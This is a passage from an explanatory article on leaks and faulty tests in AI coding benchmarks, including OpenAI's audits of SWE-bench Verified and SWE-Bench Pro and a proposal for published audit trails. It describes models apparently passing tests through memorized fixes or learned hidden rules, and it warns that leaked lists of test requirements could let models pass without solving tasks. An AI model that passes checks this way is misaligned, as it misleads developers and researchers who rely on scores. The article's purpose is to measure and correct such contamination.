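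Some of these matches could be good guesses. Music textbooks give typical vocal ranges, and a model asked to list instructions may invent plausible ones. Kimi K3's results give a rough idea of how often guesses match, unless it had also seen some of the tests. K3.1 Pro may guess better than its predecessor, but 34 matches against 6 is a large difference for better guessing to explain.

Schaeffer and Räuker also edited a task so that its files contradicted a hidden rule, and K3.1 Pro kept following that rule. Guessing does not easily explain this, because a model that had only guessed the rule would have good reason to drop it once the files contradicted it. A similar check would make the MaxxBench results much easier to interpret.

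The experiments don't show how the model learned the rules. The developer may have trained it on text that included the tests. Or the model may have practiced on the tasks while the hidden tests graded its attempts, and learned the rules from the grades. A similarity filter could not find the second kind of leak, because no document in the training data would need to contain the rules.

### SWE-bench Verified: cleaned in 2024, abandoned in 2026

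SWE-bench Verified is a cleaned version of SWE-bench, made to remove faulty items rather than leaked ones. Some of the original tests rejected correct solutions, others failed at random depending on the computer's setup, and some issues were too vague. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 items, with three judging each one independently, and kept 500, which it released in August 2024 (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

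By February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the benchmark. It selected the 138 items that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and another team checked every fault they reported.

| Fault | Share of the 138 items | Number of items (calculated) |
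|---|---|---|
| Tests require a detail that the issue doesn't mention | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for functions that the issue doesn't ask for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In one item, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. A correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another, the original programmers fixed three faults at once. The issue describes only one of these faults, but the tests check all three.

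The 59.4% applies only to items that o3 had trouble with. The 82 faulty items make up 16.4% of the full benchmark, so the audit doesn't necessarily conflict with Epoch AI's view that the benchmark's error rate is relatively low. But the true share may be higher than 16.4%, because nobody audited the other 362 items. Overly lenient tests would be most common among those unaudited items, since such tests let wrong solutions pass.

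If no model could solve the 82 faulty items without inside knowledge, the highest score a model could legitimately reach would be 83.6%. The best model had already scored 80.9%. A model could score much higher only by guessing what the tests required or by having learned it in training.

OpenAI found signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that it considered almost impossible. The tests for one item require a new Django parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter with this name around version 4.1. Faulty tests like these increase the effect of a leak, because a model that has seen the fix can pass them, while an equally able model that hasn't seen it usually can't.

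OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for contamination. For each item, GPT-5 had 15 turns to get the tested model to reveal details of the issue or the fix. Because GPT-5 knew the answers, a judge model checked that it hadn't given too much away in the strongest cases. OpenAI's researchers read the published examples themselves.

In the Django username item, Gemini 3 Flash received only the item's identification number but produced the issue's main details and the exact change from `$` to `\Z`, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced, word for word, a comment from code that another fix had deleted. In a third item, GPT-5.2 received part of an issue about missing usernames and produced the condition from the reference fix, including a check for missing passwords that was not in the text it received.

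These examples show that the models had seen some of the items, but not how many. OpenAI doesn't report what share of the 500 items leaked or estimate how many points the leaks added. It does report evidence that models were more likely to solve items they had seen in training, but not the size of the effect.

OpenAI could have repaired the tests and published a new version, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath. Datacurve made a smaller repair when it removed unreliable tests from DeepSWE and changed how it grades solutions. According to *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), scores and model rankings stayed close to those on the first version.

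Repairing SWE-bench Verified would have solved only part of the problem. Better tests would stop rewarding models for recalling names like `get_annotation`, but the tasks' solutions would still be in the training data. This was less of a difficulty for Epoch AI because FrontierMath's problems are mostly private. Instead of repairing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, advised other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro in the meantime.

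### The successor turns out to be faulty

SWE-Bench Pro, made by Scale AI, also uses past changes to real projects, but its tasks are larger. In its search, OpenAI found fewer and milder leaks in this benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete reference fix. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, this time with AI agents doing much of the work. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two groups then reviewed these tasks:

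- AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. They judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five software engineers reviewed each task. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimates the share at about 30%. The real figure could be higher, because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that passed the filter.

Some of these faults can lower scores, as when tests require unstated details or instructions omit requirements or mislead the model. Other tests check too little, which can raise scores by letting incomplete solutions pass. The engineers considered insufficient checking the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents considered it the main fault in 4.1%.

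A model that solved every sound task and none of the broken ones would score about 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Lenient tests probably explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses or memorized solutions may explain others, but the total score doesn't distinguish between these causes.

The two audits don't show which benchmark is worse, because the first covered only items that o3 often failed, while the second screened all the tasks. The second audit does show that switching to a new benchmark can remove known faults but introduce others that haven't been found yet.

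### Why the two scores can't be subtracted

If a model scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified and 60% on SWE-Bench Pro, we can't conclude that leaks added 20 points to the first score, because SWE-Bench Pro was not designed as a matched replacement set.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro (public) | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 | 113 |
| Languages | Python | Python, Go, TypeScript, JavaScript | Python, Go, TypeScript, JavaScript, Rust |
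| Average size of the reference fix | 13 lines in 1.2 files | 361 lines in 5.4 files | 730 lines in 7.2 files |

The languages and task counts for the first two benchmarks come from *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, a page by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and the sizes of the fixes come from *SWE-Touch*. The average reference fix in SWE-Bench Pro is 27 times as long as in SWE-bench Verified, so even an uncontaminated model would almost certainly score lower on Pro than on Verified.

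The subtraction would be misleading, as past scores show. When the best score on SWE-Bench Pro was 23.3%, the best on SWE-bench Verified was already above 70%, a difference of about 50 points. Eight months later, the best SWE-Bench Pro score was 80.3%, so the difference could not have been more than 20 points, even if a model had scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified. Nobody had removed the leaked items in the meantime, but models had become much better at long tasks, and some may have memorized parts of SWE-Bench Pro as well.

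The faulty tests add a further error. Tests that are too strict lower a score, tests that are too lenient raise it, and the two benchmarks contain different mixtures of both.

Clean reference models could in principle show how much of the difference comes from difficulty. But a coding model old enough to be clean might solve so few of the long tasks that its score would be of little use for predicting how a current model would do.

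### An audit trail instead of a new benchmark

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for anyone who publishes coding scores. The published audit trail should describe how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the benchmark's makers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If one part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the audit trail should also include a second score for that part.

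Suppose two models each solve 400 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified, for a score of 80%. Model A passes 10 of the 82 faulty items and model B passes 40.

| | Full benchmark | Without the 82 faulty items | Faulty items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 400 of 500 (80%) | 390 of 418 (93%) | 10 of 82 (12%) |
| Model B | 400 of 500 (80%) | 360 of 418 (86%) | 40 of 82 (49%) |

The second score puts model A ahead. The last column is also useful because a model that passes many tests with unstated requirements may have seen the fixes. Anyone with the list of faulty items and a model's old item-by-item results could calculate both figures, even if the model is no longer available.

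But Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its findings without labels for the individual tasks, so outsiders cannot do this calculation. Developers choosing between two models, or researchers studying progress since 2024, can learn from OpenAI's posts that many tasks are faulty but not which results to discard.

A second score has the same weaknesses as any clean-subset score. OpenAI looked for faults only among the items that o3 did not solve consistently, so removing the faulty ones leaves an easier test. o3 already solved 362 of the 418 remaining items consistently, which leaves little room to distinguish today's best models. The remaining items may also have leaked.

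It is therefore reasonable to stop using SWE-bench Verified to compare the newest models. But retiring it doesn't help anyone interpret the scores from the previous 18 months, whereas an audit trail would. Retirement also doesn't stop companies from publishing doubtful scores. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's April 2026 announcement of GPT-5.5 included a SWE-Bench Pro score with a footnote about evidence of memorization.

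OpenAI's longer-term plan is to have experts write new benchmarks, in some cases privately. Private tasks are less likely to leak, but outsiders can't check them for faults. The GPT-5.5 announcement also reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but did not describe the benchmark's contents or any review of it. Ganhotra wants the same rule to apply to such tests.

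The proposal carries a risk for benchmarks still in use. If a public list of the unstated details that tests require ended up in training data, models could pass those tests without solving the tasks any better. The makers could publish the identification numbers of the faulty tasks now and hold back the details until they repair the tests or retire the benchmark. OpenAI no longer recommends either of the benchmarks it audited, so it has less reason to withhold the labels for them.
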